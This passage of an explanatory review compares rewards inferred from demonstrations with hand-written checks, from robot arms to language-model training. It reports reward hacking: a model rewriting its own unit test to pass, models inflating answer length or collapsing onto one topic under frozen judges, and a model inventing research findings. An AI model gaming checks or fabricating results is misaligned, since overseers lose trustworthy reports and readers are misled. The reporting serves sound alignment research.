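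The recordings also do not establish how bad a crash is. Operators' precautions can give a minimum. If they give up 10 points to avoid a 1% risk of crashing, a crash must be at least as bad as losing 1,000 points. A maximum requires evidence of a risk they accepted. If they knowingly took a risk of one in 100,000 to save 10 points, a crash is at most as bad as losing a million points. These limits differ by a factor of 1,000, and both assume that the operators judged the risks correctly.

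This uncertainty can change the policy, as it did in the BROIL experiment with red cells. In a similar grid used by Brown and Niekum, the policy trained on the most probable reward would cross red cells, while a policy chosen to reduce regret under the less favourable rewards avoided them.

### Features that never come apart

Suppose every well-lit street in the first town also has smooth paving, and operators prefer these streets. Let a be the value of good lighting and b the value of smooth paving. The recordings might show that a + b = 2, but they can't distinguish a = 2, b = 0 from a = 0, b = 2. An algorithm may guess that a = b = 1. In a town with smooth, dark streets and rough, well-lit ones, these three possibilities lead to different routes.

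More trips on the same streets won't resolve this, and they won't reveal the penalty for ice either, because no driver encountered any. An engineer who knows the right values can avoid both problems by writing the reward by hand, but one who had watched only these trips would also be guessing.

### A robot arm that didn't reach

In *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (2019), Palan, Landolfi and colleagues found a case where demonstrations alone led to a badly wrong reward. Fifteen people each used two methods to teach a robot arm to reach a target while avoiding a block and staying low over the table. In one, they steered the arm through the task five times with a keyboard, and Bayesian IRL inferred a reward. In the other, they gave one demonstration and then answered 15 questions about which of two motions was better. The researchers trained policies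 on both rewards in simulation and ran them on the real arm in a new layout.

The arm taught only by demonstrations often didn't try to reach the target. In several cases, the inferred reward put too much weight on avoiding the block. In one test layout, the block was closer to the arm than it had been during training, so the penalty for going near it was larger than the reward for reaching the target.

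Participants thought the arm taught with comparisons did the task better, and they preferred that way of teaching (p = 0.02 for each). Many had struggled with the keyboard, but judging a motion doesn't require being able to perform it. But they didn't find the combined method significantly easier, and several complained about waiting roughly 45 seconds for each question.

The demonstration was still useful. In simulations where the researchers knew the true weights, an algorithm that started with one demonstration learned as much from 10 comparisons as one that started without a demonstration learned from 20 to 35. On the arm task, starting with three demonstrations worked worse than starting with one. Palan and colleagues attribute this to poor demonstrations, which can make the algorithm more certain of the wrong weights.

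The study doesn't show that IRL generally performs this badly. Palan and colleagues expect that better features and more varied training layouts would have fixed the problem. Their formula for learning from demonstrations also omits the normalising term Z, so it can raise a feature's weight even when every alternative motion would have scored just as highly on that feature. If the five-demonstration method used the same formula, the omission could explain part of its failure. The study didn't include a hand-engineered reward, although a simple one might well have worked for this task.

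### What failures add

Recordings of failures can show an algorithm what to avoid. Shiarlis, Messias and Whiteson (2016), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Failure*, modified maximum causal entropy IRL to use them. Their reward has two sets of weights. One set makes the policy's feature totals match those of the successful demonstrations. The other pushes the totals away from those of the failures:

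w_F = (μ(π) − μ_F) / λ

Suppose failed trips average 6 seconds close to pedestrians and the current policy averages 2. The extra weight on closeness is then −4/λ, a penalty. The algorithm starts with a large λ, so failures have little influence at first, and gradually reduces λ. Failed trips can share features with successful ones, such as reaching the customer. As the policy gets closer to the successes on a shared feature, the difference between the policy and the failures shrinks, and so does the failures' influence on that feature's weight.

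In a simulated task, a robot had to reach a target while avoiding an obstacle. The reward inferred from successful demonstrations alone was flat around the obstacle, while adding failed demonstrations gave that area a low reward. Policies trained with failures also earned more true reward, including when the failed demonstrations had reached the target. The advantage remained when the successful demonstrations covered 2,000 starting positions and the failed ones covered only five.

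Shiarlis and colleagues also recorded 47 successful trips by a real robot moving around people. For safety, they recorded 59 failures in a simulator, deliberately making the robot run into people or follow them. They had no true reward for this task, so they inferred one reward from each set of recordings, treated both as true, and generated new demonstrations from them. The method that used failures came closer than ordinary IRL to the behaviour that the "success" reward favoured, but it was no better at avoiding the behaviour that the "failure" reward favoured, which ordinary IRL already avoided. The result doesn't show whether people would have preferred the robot's behaviour.

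Recording a failure doesn't show how serious it is, since a scuffed wheel and an injured pedestrian may both be labeled "failed". Someone also has to think of a failure before staging it, just as they would before writing a penalty for it.

### Choosing further evidence

A piece of feedback reveals different things depending on what else the person could have chosen. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) treats every kind of feedback as a choice that people make more often when it leads to a higher reward. In a comparison, the alternatives are two motions. In a demonstration, they are all the motions the person could have performed. A person who switches a robot off prefers having it stand still to whatever it was about to do. In one of the paper's examples, a robot can cross a rug or go round it. If both motions end at the goal, comparing them shows how the person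 feels about the robot crossing the rug, but not how much they value reaching the goal.

The company can therefore choose evidence that varies whatever its recordings leave open:

| Open question | Useful evidence |
|---|---|
| Do operators prefer good lighting or smooth paving? | Demonstrations on streets with only one of them |
| Which of two untried routes is better? | A comparison between the routes |
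| What should the vehicle do in places that only it reaches? | Corrections while it drives |
| What does a bad trip look like? | Recordings of failures |
| How bad is a crash, and is the memorial garden off limits? | A stated penalty or rule |

Villin and colleagues proved that, under their assumptions, one round of demonstrations in every available environment yields some information about every part of the reward that those environments can reveal. The starting point of a demonstration also affects how much it reveals. Bajgar and colleagues found that an earlier method repeatedly selected a cell with no exit as the starting point. All actions there were equally good, so the demonstrator's choices looked uncertain, but observing more of them gave the algorithm no new information.

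Corrections and rules also need interpretation. Jeon and colleagues warn that an algorithm can be wrong about which alternatives a person had. If a dropped connection prevents a supervisor from stopping the vehicle, the algorithm may treat the lack of intervention as approval. A rule such as "keep off the grass" avoids the need to infer a preference from behaviour, but the vehicle still has to recognise grass.

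## Hand-engineered checks and demonstration-based rewards for language models

Developers use both kinds of reward to train language models. The model is the policy, the state is the prompt plus the text written so far, and each action adds one token (a word or part of a word). *Inverse-RLignment* (2024), an early attempt to learn rewards from demonstrated answers, notes that the dynamics are known and deterministic, because each new token is added to the end of the text. Changed dynamics therefore matter much less than they do for a vehicle, at least for a model that only writes. Strong optimisation is a bigger concern, because developers train these models heavily on whatever reward they have.

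### Checks, preferences and demonstrations

Hand-engineered rewards for language models are mostly programs that check answers. A unit test runs the model's code and checks for the expected output, while an answer checker compares the model's final answer with a reference solution. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) describes reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards as using a rule-based program in place of a model of human preferences. For tasks that no program can check, developers can write a rubric, a list of criteria that another language model uses to score answers. Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone*, warn that good rubrics often require expert knowledge and that a model trained directly on rubric scores may learn to exploit them.

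Most inferred rewards for language models come from preferences. People choose between two answers to the same prompt, and an algorithm fits a reward that predicts their choices. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) says preferences are popular because annotators can easily supply them in large numbers. Developers usually use demonstrations, which are prompts paired with good answers, for supervised fine-tuning, the language-model version of behavioural cloning.

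IRL uses the same demonstrations to fit a reward. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, give the model of behaviour behind it:

π(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β)

Here x is the prompt, y the answer, π₀ the starting model and r the reward. A larger β keeps the trained model closer to the starting one. As in maximum entropy IRL, the algorithm searches for the reward that makes the demonstrations most probable. Nobody can list every possible answer to a real prompt, so practical methods sample answers from the current model, then raise the reward of the demonstrations and lower the reward of the samples.

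Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, did this by pairing each demonstration with the model's own answer and treating the demonstration as the preferred one. They fitted a reward to these pairs, trained the model on it, and repeated the process. In a summarising task, the demonstrations came from a model almost seven times as large. The smaller model's summaries beat the larger one's in 24% of comparisons after cloning and in 33% after IRL. But the larger model had learned from human preferences, so its demonstrations passed on some of that information.

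On chat data, the same method raised the average score on six general benchmarks from 60.0% to 62.8%. But the learned reward's accuracy on the safety part of a reward benchmark fell from 62% to 49%, about the same as guessing. Zeng and colleagues tested their method only against other ways of learning from demonstrations, so the results don't show how it compares with a hand-engineered reward.

### Learning without the checker

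Mathematics and code allow a direct comparison, because researchers can train one model on a checker and another on a reward inferred from demonstrations, without access to the checker. The checker is also the true reward, as the formula for running forwards was for the ant, so the comparison measures how much worse or better an inferred reward performs than a correct hand-engineered one.

*Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) uses one language model as both policy and critic. The policy answers a question, and the critic compares that answer with an expert's and either picks the one it judges to be the expert's or declares a tie. The policy earns a reward when the critic picks the policy's answer, and a smaller reward for a tie. Bou and colleagues instead train a separate judge that evaluates one answer at a time. The reward is the judge's estimate of the probability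 that the answer came from the reference set.

| Task | Cloning | Inferred reward | Checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making 24 from four numbers (Cai and colleagues) | 40.7% | 54.4% | 57.7% |
| General mathematics, largest model (Cai and colleagues) | 42.3% | 57.5% | 66.2% |
| Multiplying four-digit numbers (Bou and colleagues) | 0.5% | 94.9% | 93.8% |
| Arithmetic puzzle in code (Bou and colleagues) | 44.9% | 87.8% | 85.8% |
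| Finding a molecule's formula (Bou and colleagues) | 94.5% | 81.6% | 67.9% |

The checker won both of the first two comparisons, by about 3 points in the number game and 9 in general mathematics. Anyone can check an answer in the number game with a little arithmetic, but recognising a correct answer in general mathematics may require solving the problem, which a critic no more capable than the policy often can't do.

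The inferred reward did better in the later study. It roughly tied with the checker on multiplication and the code puzzle, and clearly beat it on molecular formulas. However, these results used large judges, and Bou and colleagues acknowledge that some tasks needed a judge much larger than the model being trained. With smaller judges, the scores were 86.1%, 71.8% and 77.3%. A large judge can probably already do some arithmetic and chemistry, so the inferred reward didn't come entirely from the demonstrations. They also trained for longer with the inferred reward than with the checker and reported each run's best score, which gave the longer runs more chances at a high score.

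An inferred reward can beat a correct checker by distinguishing between wrong answers. The training algorithm gives the model several attempts at each prompt and reinforces the ones that score above average. If every attempt is wrong, the checker scores them all 0 and the model learns nothing from that prompt. A judge might score them 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, so the model can still learn from the best of them. The inferred reward then works rather like shaping. An engineer could do something similar by giving partial credit for each element counted correctly. Bou and colleagues measured how far each formula was from the right one, but only to evaluate the models, so their inferred reward beat an all-or-nothing checker, not the best one an engineer could write. On this task, simple cloning worked better than training with any of the rewards.

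Another method learns from experts' written reasoning as well as their answers. In *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the best version of the inferred reward beat cloning in seven of nine combinations of model and test. However, the method relies on a kind of checking, because it treats the model's own reasoning as a good example whenever the final answer agrees with the expert's. Scoring each token separately made training unstable. One model solved 85.8% of school mathematics problems when the reward scored only the end of each solution, and 38.4% when it scored every token.

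### A test that the model can edit

*Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026) studied training with a flawed checker. The model had to solve an arithmetic puzzle by completing one code file and returning a second file, the test, unchanged. The training reward was computed by running the model's solution against the model's copy of the test, so the model could earn full reward by rewriting the test instead of solving the puzzle.

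The researchers trained the same cloned model with several rewards. They had also deliberately included cheating in 10% of the demonstrations.

- With the checker alone, the rate of cheating ended above 96%. A penalty for moving away from the cloned model didn't prevent this at either strength they tried.
- With only a discriminator that separated demonstrations from the model's answers, there was little cheating but no meaningful improvement at the puzzle.
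- With the two rewards multiplied together, cheating fell to 1% and the share of puzzles truly solved rose from 20% to about 60%.

Multiplying the two scores means an answer needs both to be high to earn a high reward. Suppose the discriminator gives 0.9 to honest-looking answers and 0.05 to answers with a rewritten test. A cheating answer that passes earns 1 × 0.05 = 0.05, while an honest correct answer earns 1 × 0.9 = 0.9. If the scores were added, the cheating answer would earn 1.05, more than the 0.9 for an honest attempt that fails.

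Cheating rose briefly early in training. Damani and colleagues suggest that the discriminator then began to classify rewritten tests as typical of the model, so cheating no longer increased the reward. This protection depends on the demonstrations being mostly honest. As with the golf cart's tilted scanner, demonstrations compensated for a fault that nobody had corrected. An engineer who notices the flaw can run the original test instead, and a model trained that way did slightly better than the one trained with the combined reward.

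In the study's other coding task, which had sound tests, models learned to fix bugs in short programs, with instructions not to rewrite everything. The model trained on unit tests alone rewrote whole programs anyway. Training on the discriminator alone led to small edits like those people make, but didn't improve accuracy. The combined reward raised accuracy from 50% to 65% and kept the edits small. Damani and colleagues explain that a demonstration clearly shows the size of an edit but only implies that it is correct. A larger judge may be able to infer correctness too. The one Bou and colleagues used on a version of the arithmetic puzzle did so without a checker.

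### An inferred reward with eight features

Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, tested an inferred reward on ordinary requests for help, where no program can check the answer. Their method, PARED, is unusual because people can read the reward it learns:

1. Collect demonstrations. GPT-5.1 answered 2,000 prompts twice, once for an adult and once for a child.
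2. Describe each answer with eight numbers: its helpfulness and harmlessness as another language model rates them, its length, and the proportions of five topics.
3. For each audience, fit a discriminator that uses these numbers, their squares and their products to tell demonstrations from the model's own answers.
4. Use the logarithm of the discriminator's probability as the reward. An answer with an 80% probability of being a demonstration scores −0.22, and one with a 20% probability scores −1.61.
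5. Pick the highest-scoring of several answers, or train the model on the reward while refitting the discriminator to its latest answers.

Picking the best of 16 answers helped only a little. The chosen answer beat a randomly selected alternative in 58.2% of comparisons, excluding ties. The 16 answers were often similar, which limited the gain from choosing among them.

The training experiments include a hand-engineered reward, the plain average of the helpfulness and harmlessness ratings. Wiliński and colleagues trained on both rewards for the same number of steps, with the same learning rate and the same penalty for moving away from the starting model. The table shows how often each trained model's answers beat those of the original model, according to another language model and again without ties:

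| Training | Qwen model | Gemma model |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning only | 79.0% | 50.1% |
| Hand-engineered reward | 72.4% | 68.4% |
| PARED | 72.1% | 51.7% |
| Cloning, then hand-engineered reward | 73.8% | 75.9% |
| Cloning, then PARED | 85.8% | 61.8% |

The hand-engineered reward did better in both comparisons on Gemma. On Qwen, the two rewards tied without cloning, and PARED did clearly better after cloning. PARED also helped with only 500 demonstrations, where cloning gave Qwen a win rate of 57.9% and adding PARED raised it to 65.5%.

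This comparison of the two kinds of reward was close to fair, but PARED had some advantages. It could use length and topic, and it had separate weights for adults and children. The hand-engineered reward gave its two ratings equal weight for everyone, and nobody tuned it. That makes the hand-engineered reward's two wins more impressive and its loss less significant. A single language model judged all the answers, and its judgments may not match people's. Despite the paper's title, the demonstrations also came from a language model.

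It is also unclear why PARED helped after cloning. The cloned Qwen model's answers were already close to the demonstrations on the eight features, and training on PARED moved them further away even as the win rate rose, so closer imitation on those features can't explain the improvement.

### Rewards that stop updating

Wiliński and colleagues also fitted the discriminator once, froze it, and trained the cloned Qwen model on the resulting reward. The model's average answer grew from 574 tokens to 1,480, although the demonstrations averaged 532. By the end, the discriminator scored a demonstration higher than one of the model's answers only about 8% of the time.

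The frozen reward's weights show how this could happen. Longer answers had been somewhat more typical of the demonstrations, so the discriminator gave positive weights to length and to its square. For adults, these weights were 2.57 and 2.75, with length measured in units of 2,048 tokens. Lengthening an answer from 574 to 1,480 tokens adds about 2.36 to the log-odds that it is a demonstration, which multiplies the odds by more than ten. This calculation omits the products of length with the other features, which also affect the score.

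Refitting stopped the exploitation, and average length ended at 648 tokens. The win rate was 85.8% with refitting and 58.1% with a frozen reward. But when the researchers removed length from the features, the frozen reward reached 83.7% and the refitted one 84.6%. This one manual change raised the win rate nearly as much as continual refitting did, and an engineer could have spotted the need for that change by reading the weights.

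A frozen judge also failed when Bou and colleagues trained a model to write abstracts like those of biomedical papers without telling the model the subject. The judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, saw each generated abstract beside a real one and had to pick the real one. The researchers told it that the real abstracts were biomedical. The model's reward rose steadily, but 125 of its last 128 abstracts were about microplastics in Pacific oysters. With a judge that kept training on the model's latest output, nearly all the abstracts became biomedical and their variety recovered.

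The frozen judge had written instructions, while PARED's frozen discriminator had learned from demonstrations, and models exploited both. The arithmetic test was fixed too. These experiments suggest that updating a reward protects it from exploitation more than inferring it does. They don't establish whether a written or an inferred reward would fail first if both stayed fixed, because neither Wiliński and colleagues nor Damani and colleagues compared the two across different amounts of training. A more informative experiment would freeze a carefully tuned written reward and an inferred one, train models on each for a set time, ten times as long and a hundred times as long, and have people judge the answers at every stage.

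Updating also can't help when imitation is the wrong goal. In their most ambitious test, Bou and colleagues trained a model to write abstracts for medical grant proposals from the titles alone. When biomedical researchers tried to tell its abstracts from real ones, they were wrong 55% of the time, compared with 21–37% for abstracts by three leading commercial models. But the model had no research results to work from, so it invented the preliminary findings in its abstracts. A reward for resembling real proposals encourages convincing inventions. Bou and colleagues propose giving both the model and the judge real results.

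### A reward built for reuse

A practical drawback of refitting is that it keeps the reward tied to the model training on it. Malomgré and Simoens (2026), in *Interactionless Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that this wastes alignment work, because developers can't simply reuse the old reward with a new model or easily correct a mistake without retraining. Malomgré and Simoens propose learning the reward from expert data alone, with no policy involved, so that people can inspect, edit and reuse it.

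The method first scores how well a state fits the expert data. An adjustable function turns this score into a reward, so an engineer can change how heavily it penalizes unusual states without retraining the scoring model. Teams of AI programs then search for cases where the reward is wrong, and human experts review the most important ones. Before a person approves a correction, it must withstand further attacks and pass tests that good behaviour still scores well.

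The case for this is so far an argument rather than an experimental result. The paper appeared in a conference track for speculative ideas. It illustrates the method in a toy three-dimensional world, where an audit finds a region that wrongly receives a high reward and a correction removes the error. It also describes a possible design for language models. The toy example doesn't show whether a finished reward would remain reliable when a capable model trains on it.

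The experiments with frozen rewards give reason for doubt. A reward learned without examples of a policy's behaviour is not corrected in the regions that policy reaches. Malomgré and Simoens acknowledge that, without negative examples, their method marks regions outside the expert data as bad only implicitly, and they rely on the auditors to find the errors. This could work well for a readable reward like PARED's, where a large positive weight on length is easy to notice. With a neural network, the auditors would have to find each error before policy training does, and that training is a very thorough search.

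They suggest adding the learned reward as potential-based shaping to avoid distorting the main task. But if cheating on a test is optimal under the main reward, it remains optimal with this shaping. Where the main reward leads to unsafe behaviour, they would instead apply the learned reward as a hard penalty, and any errors in it would then affect what the policy does.
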